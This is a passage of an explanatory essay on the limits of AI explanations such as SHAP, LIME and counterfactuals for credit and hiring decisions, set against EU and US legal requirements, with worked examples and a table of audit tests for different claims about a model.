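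The EU's Court of Justice went further on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the judgment, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the company responsible must explain which of the person's data it used and how, by describing "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step is enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

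The judgment therefore requires an account of the procedure as applied to one person, but not a ranking of features by importance. The Court also thought it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual, telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

SHAP values can help describe how a company used someone's data, but they do not supply the counterfactual. Under the income model, that same applicant has SHAP values of −1 for income and −0.6 for years in the job, so an average income would raise the score from −1.6 to −0.6. The bank would then approve the loan if its pass mark were −0.7 but not if it were −0.5, and the SHAP values would be the same in both cases.

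A newer right covers consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effects on the decision. Applicants can also ask for human intervention and a review. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, whereas the GDPR right is tied to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, however, the Court counted a credit score as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

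Two articles of the EU's AI Act add requirements for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and recruitment. Article 13 requires a system's provider to make it transparent enough for its deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Górski argues that Article 86 does not cover consumer credit, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. If so, Article 86 would matter more for uses such as recruitment.

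An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 is one of the postponed duties, and Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category.

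Caraker and colleagues argue that whenever features are correlated at all, a provider that fails to disclose unstable rankings may breach Article 13. This is too broad, because Article 13 does not require feature rankings and the paper's own tests found correlated features with stable ranks. The argument is stronger against a provider that gives a bank a ranking to rely on, knowing that the ranking changes each time the model is retrained.

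| Law or guidance | What it requires | What importance scores can supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | reasons for one refusal | the reasons, if they come from the deployed model |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | a ranking of factors that lowered one credit score | the ranking |
| US model-risk guidance (not binding) | a procedure for checking models | one optional check |
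| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | the procedure applied to one person, perhaps with a counterfactual | which data counted, but not what would change the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | logic and effects of automated processing | part of the logic |
| AI Act, Article 13 | information for the deployer | help with interpreting outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | some main elements, but not the role |

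### Does the explanation help the person?

Several papers from 2026 argue that companies can formally meet these requirements without helping anyone. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Methods such as SHAP were made for developers, and in Górski's earlier studies lawyers were unsure what to do with the output of these methods. *An Uninterpretable Right: Legal and Practical Limits of the Right to an Explanation* also argues that such rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning differ so deeply.

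Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain them. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, rather than report which neurons fired during the case. A bank should likewise say why the data it used were relevant and how the score fitted into its decision.

A bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why the model refused the loan. Both Regulation B and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment require the explanation to describe what the lender actually did. Górski's proposal avoids this problem only if the justification is added to an accurate account of the model, as in the paper's definition of a broad right to explanation.

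Common explanations are also of limited use to people who think a decision is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove that these explanations can at best reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's data. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval. That is suspicious, and the model is probably wrong about some similar applicants, but it may still be right about this one. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a version of Shapley values even less suitable, because it relies heavily on predictions for cases far from the applicant's.

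They name three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data:** the bank recorded a debt that the applicant had already paid, and the model approves the loan once the record is right.
- **Evidence the model ignored:** a student accused of cheating by software produces dated drafts of the essay.
- **Conflicting models:** other models from the same training process, with equal support from the data, would have approved the loan.

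The paper derives a lower bound on the chance of error when models conflict. If 18 of 25 equally good models refuse an applicant and 7 approve, at least 7 (28%) must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. This doesn't show that the deployed model is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the errors are the 7 approvals. The bound describes the training process, so an applicant could use it more convincingly to request a human review than to demand a loan. If all 25 models refuse the applicant, the bound is zero, even if the main reasons differ between models, as could happen in the simulation by Caraker and colleagues.

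Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals. They separate three purposes of an explanation: justifying the use of a model for everyone, helping a person get a better decision next time, and helping them overturn the decision they already received. A counterfactual such as "approved if income were $5,000 higher" suits the second purpose, but it is an inefficient way to find out that the bank recorded the wrong income, because the message looks the same whether or not the record is correct.

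Some critics think that the right to an explanation demands too much. They argue that banks and public offices have never had to be this transparent about human decisions, so a stricter rule for algorithms could be a double standard. Counterfactuals partly answer this objection because they are easy to produce and do not require the company to disclose how its model works.

Both papers propose letting applicants test the model themselves with a limited number of queries. Someone who suspects a mistake could enter their true income and see whether the decision changes. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) instead matches existing explanation methods to the AI Act's requirements by how faithful, robust and complex the methods are.

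If applicants could run tests themselves, they would also depend less on the lender, which can otherwise choose the method, baseline or model whose explanation suits it best. But the testing tool would have to account for correlated features. If an applicant changes the income entered from $40,000 to $50,000 and the tool leaves the debt-to-income ratio at 50%, it will evaluate someone whose yearly debt payments have risen from $20,000 to $25,000.

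## Direct tests, grouped scores and matching a measure to a claim

An applicant who enters a different income in a testing tool finds out directly whether the model's output changes. People often try to infer this from a SHAP score instead, assuming that a score near zero means a change would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for flexible models such as neural networks, this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. The problem arises even in a model with one feature, so it does not depend on correlation between features.

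### What a score reveals about a change

The theorem covers every method whose scores have two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a set of reference cases, as the efficiency axiom requires of Shapley values.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

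Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. In a model of this additive form, with fj as the function for feature j, the two properties leave only one possible score:

Score(j) = fj(xj) − average of fj over the reference cases

The average depends on the function's values for everyone, whereas the effect of a small change depends only on its values near the applicant. Suppose that half of all applicants earn $40,000 and half earn $80,000, and that a model adds points for income by one of four rules:

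| Rule | Points at $40,000 | Points at $45,000 | Points at $80,000 | SHAP value at $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

For someone earning $40,000, a $5,000 raise makes no difference under rule A, helps under rule B and hurts under rule C, but the SHAP value is −1 under all three. The raise also makes no difference under rule D, but there the SHAP value is positive.

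The proof generalises this trick. It keeps the model's behaviour the same near the applicant and changes it elsewhere to give the score any desired value. This requires some reference cases outside the neighbourhood and a class of models flexible enough to change there alone, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a hypothesis test. An auditor sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output stays the same when a feature changes by up to δ, or that it changes by at least ε. Specificity is the probability of correctly reporting no change, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting a real one, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem is

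specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and reports a change 30% of the time already reaches this limit, with 30% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the model's response, or predicted whether the response would be unusually large. In almost all the tests, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

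The direction test was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treated a high score as a prediction that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model with a positive weight, everyone whose feature value is below average has a negative SHAP value, so this reading fails about half the time, even though an analyst who knows the average could work out the weight. This probably also explains why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, since no value lies below that. The theorem does not depend on this reading, because it allows the auditor to interpret the scores in any way.

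Gradients are not a general solution either. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that they are reliable for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model, because a curve can be flat at one point and steep right beside it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

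A SHAP value is still accurate as a comparison with the average. Under rules A, B and C, the applicant on $40,000 did get one point less than average, and American credit notices report this kind of shortfall. But it is a mistake to infer from the shortfall what a raise would do.

### Asking the model directly

The alternative is to change the input and run the model again. In the version that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, the auditor tries n random changes of up to δ and reports a dependence if the output ever moves. This never reports a change that doesn't exist, so its specificity is 1. If L is the steepest slope the model can have and the auditor varies p features at once, they give the sensitivity as

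1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

Their example is a watermark of ten pixels, with L = 1, changes of up to 5% and an effect of at least 1%. They say that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries, but by their formula 20,000 queries give 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

The formula can also underestimate the number of queries needed, because it assumes that the region where the output moves lies wholly inside the tested range. If the output moves only at the far end of the range, half of that region is cut off for each feature, and 2ε should be ε. A single feature then needs 11 random queries instead of 5, and ten features need about 22 million instead of 22,000. For one feature, random sampling uses more queries than necessary, since three evenly spaced ones would be certain to find the effect. With many features, no choice of queries avoids the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues show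 that the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features for any method that has no information about the model's structure.

An auditor rarely knows L, and tree-based models have no such limit because their predictions jump. If two queries differ only in one feature and produce different outputs, the model responds to that feature. Identical outputs show only that the model didn't respond to the values tried, unless the feature has few enough values for the auditor to try them all.

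*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses this approach to find what would help refused applicants. A feature's score is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Someone with three loans could have two, one or none. If the model would approve them with two or none but not with one, the score is 2/3. The analyst first lists the possible changes. Age, for example, cannot change at will, and a longer account history also makes the applicant older. Rules that link features like this prevent a testing tool from changing one feature while leaving another at an impossible value.

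Cheon and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of listing the top four features by SHAP or LIME. For a logistic regression trained on data from 5,842 home-equity borrowers, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could bring approval by itself. Much of this was unavoidable, because 59% of the refused applicants could not have been approved by changing any single feature. Among the other 41%, the SHAP list included a useful feature for about 55% and the LIME list for about 18%. On the German Credit data, 74% of refused applicants had a feature that could bring approval by itself, but no SHAP list included one. Leaving out features that people cannot change raised the share of SHAP lists with such a feature to 35%.

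Direct queries also revealed behaviour that no ranking would show. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or at anything below about 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approval only by earning at least $581 less. An auditor would want to know about both cases regardless of how the features ranked.

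Cheon and colleagues tried 500 changes to each continuous feature. If none succeeds, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would. The model may still use the feature. Changing it may move the score too little to reach the pass mark, or may help only when another feature changes too.

Advice based on such queries can also stop working if many applicants follow it and the lender retrains the model, because the decision boundary may move. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when the advice is to change variables that don't cause the outcome, and they recommend advising changes only to variables that do. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024) conclude more broadly that such advice is not reliably beneficial.

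### Stable or useful

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, so that a tiny change in the input never causes a large jump in the scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that this can conflict with telling people how to improve their result. The paper calls an attribution "recourse sensitive" if its scores point in a direction that leads to a good enough result whenever the person is able to change their input enough to reach one. For some continuous models, no attribution method can be both robust and recourse sensitive.

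The proof is easiest to follow for the model f(x) = x². Suppose a user can move x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Below x = −0.25, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. Above x = 0.25, only moving right works, so the score must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between these points, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

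Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects portraits if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The user could fix a rejected photo by making the background darker or lighter. For one such photo, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero. A version of LIME gave every pixel the same positive score, but brightening every pixel equally would leave the contrast unchanged.

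They suggest reporting a set of options, such as "darker or lighter", instead of a single list of scores. The conflict also disappears for simple models, such as those where the inputs that get a good result form a convex region, as in a linear model. For an auditor, the theorem means that a jump between the explanations for two similar applicants is not necessarily a fault. Reporting checklists that include a stability test should allow for this when the explanation is meant as advice.

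### Scoring correlated features as a group

Scoring correlated features together avoids much of the instability that arises when a model shifts weight between them. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose a simple way to do it for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs. The importance of one feature is the average absolute value of its curve. For a group G, the analyst adds the curves first:

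Importance(G) = average of |sum of fj(xj) over the features in G|

This requires no retraining, and the analyst can choose the groups after training the model. It gives the following scores for the income model and the neighbourhood model from the earlier loan example, with a correlation of 0.9:

| Model | Income | Neighbourhood | Both as a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income model | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
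| Neighbourhood model | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The individual scores depend heavily on which of the two models the bank trained, but the group score hardly changes. A group score can also be misleadingly low. If a model gave income a weight of 1 and the neighbourhood a weight of −1, each would score 0.80 by itself, but the group would score only 0.36 because the two contributions mostly cancel. In simulations by Bosschieter and colleagues, the group score of two features with opposing effects approached zero as their correlation approached 1.

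They applied the method to two medical datasets. The first covered 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents and was used to predict a measure of depressive symptoms from 154 features in nine groups. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five groups scored higher than it did. The top group was life events and trauma, which contains 12 closely related counts of life events. Only five of the group's features were among the top 20 individual features.

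Grouping did not remove disagreement between measures. The new method ranked neuropsychological tests third, while two permutation methods ranked them fifth and seventh. A group can also score high without adding information. A model trained on the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, although the other six had substantial scores.

The second dataset covered 105,336 hip replacement patients in Pennsylvania, of whom 0.3% died within 90 days. A group of "community" features described the area where the patient lived, including median household income, education, internet access, and the shares of residents who were foreign-born or did not speak English. This group scored about eight times as high as race, and higher than age and sex combined.

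This does not show that race hardly matters, because some of the community features may carry information about race or ethnicity. The group score cannot separate those features' contribution from that of income or internet access. This problem is more serious in lending, where a bank may generally use income but a proxy for race raises questions of discrimination. In the neighbourhood model, the group's score of 0.78 does not reveal that neighbourhood is more than twice as important as income.

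If the features in a group differ in legal status, an auditor should report each feature's score in the deployed model as well as the group's score, and change each feature separately in direct queries. Retraining without the suspect feature shows whether the bank needs it for accuracy. In the loan example with noise, dropping the neighbourhood and retraining lowers the error from 1.10 to 1.00, so the bank has no accuracy reason to keep it. This advice is an inference from the loan example, not a recommendation by Bosschieter and colleagues.

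### Five claims and their tests

Auditors can avoid much of the disagreement between measures by starting from the claim and asking what would refute it. The guide by Ewald and colleagues helps by setting out what each score implies and under which assumptions. It covers claims about association and warns against reading them as causal. The rest of the table is inference, as marked in its last column.

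| Claim | Suitable measure | Access needed | Control | Result that would refute it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This model's output changes with feature A | direct queries that change only A | permission to run the model | repeat identical inputs to rule out random variation | same output for every possible value of A, in all the cases the claim covers | inference from Bilodeau and colleagues and Cheon and colleagues |
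| A adds information beyond the rest | drop-and-refit or conditional permutation, on test data | data with outcomes, plus the training procedure or the model | the same test on a synthetic copy of A made without the outcome | accurate models whose gain from A is reliably below a minimum set in advance | measure from Ewald and colleagues, control and threshold inferred |
| A drives outcomes in the world | an experiment, or a causal estimate with stated assumptions | the people or process concerned, not just the model | a comparison group in which A is unchanged | changing A has no effect of meaningful size | warning from Ewald and colleagues, rest inferred |
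| The model treats groups differently | queries that change only the recorded group, and a comparison of decisions and errors by group | the model, its decisions, group membership and outcomes | shuffle the group labels | no change in the queries, and differences within a margin set in advance | inference |
| This component is needed for a behaviour | ablation with several replacement values | the network's internals | ablate random components of the same type and size | the behaviour survives the ablation | inference |

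Ewald and colleagues show that the two measures need different assumptions to support the claim that A adds information. A nonzero conditional permutation score is enough if the shuffling preserves the links between features. Drop-and-refit requires the models fitted with and without A to both be close to the best possible. A score of zero is weaker evidence, because a poor model may have missed the association.

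Small scores are easy to mistake for zero. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X4 is a slightly noisy copy of X3. X4 adds information beyond the other features because the outcome includes the part of X4 that X3 lacks, though the paper states that only X5 does. With the noise levels used, removing X4 would triple the best achievable error, from 0.01 to 0.03. That increase of 0.02 looks like zero on a chart scaled to X5, whose removal would add about 2. An auditor should therefore set the threshold for treating a score as zero relative to the model's error, not to the score of the highest-ranked feature.

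Ewald and colleagues describe a common way to check how high importance scores can get by chance, which is to shuffle the outcome, retrain the model and recompute the scores many times. But shuffling breaks the outcome's link with every feature at once, so this check cannot detect credit that feature A gets only through its correlation with another feature. A synthetic copy of A, such as a knockoff, is better suited to this because it keeps A's links with the other features. Ewald and colleagues also advise correcting for the number of features tested, since 40 tests of useless features at the 5% level would produce two false findings on average.

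The causal claim needs evidence from outside the model. Ewald and colleagues give the example of symptoms, which may predict a disease very well although treating them doesn't cure it. Direct queries don't provide this evidence, because they show only what the model would do with different data about the patient.

"Treats groups differently" can mean that a model uses group membership or that its outcomes differ between groups, and one can be true without the other. The income model does not use the recorded neighbourhood, yet with the earlier pass mark of 1.36, about 27% of applicants from neighbourhoods one standard deviation richer than average would pass, compared with 0.1% from neighbourhoods one standard deviation poorer. Auditors have to state in their report which claim they tested.

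The claim that a network needs a component is stronger than the claim that it uses the component, because a component in use may have a backup. To test whether the network uses a component, an auditor can measure the component's direct contribution in the intact network, or remove it together with its suspected backups.
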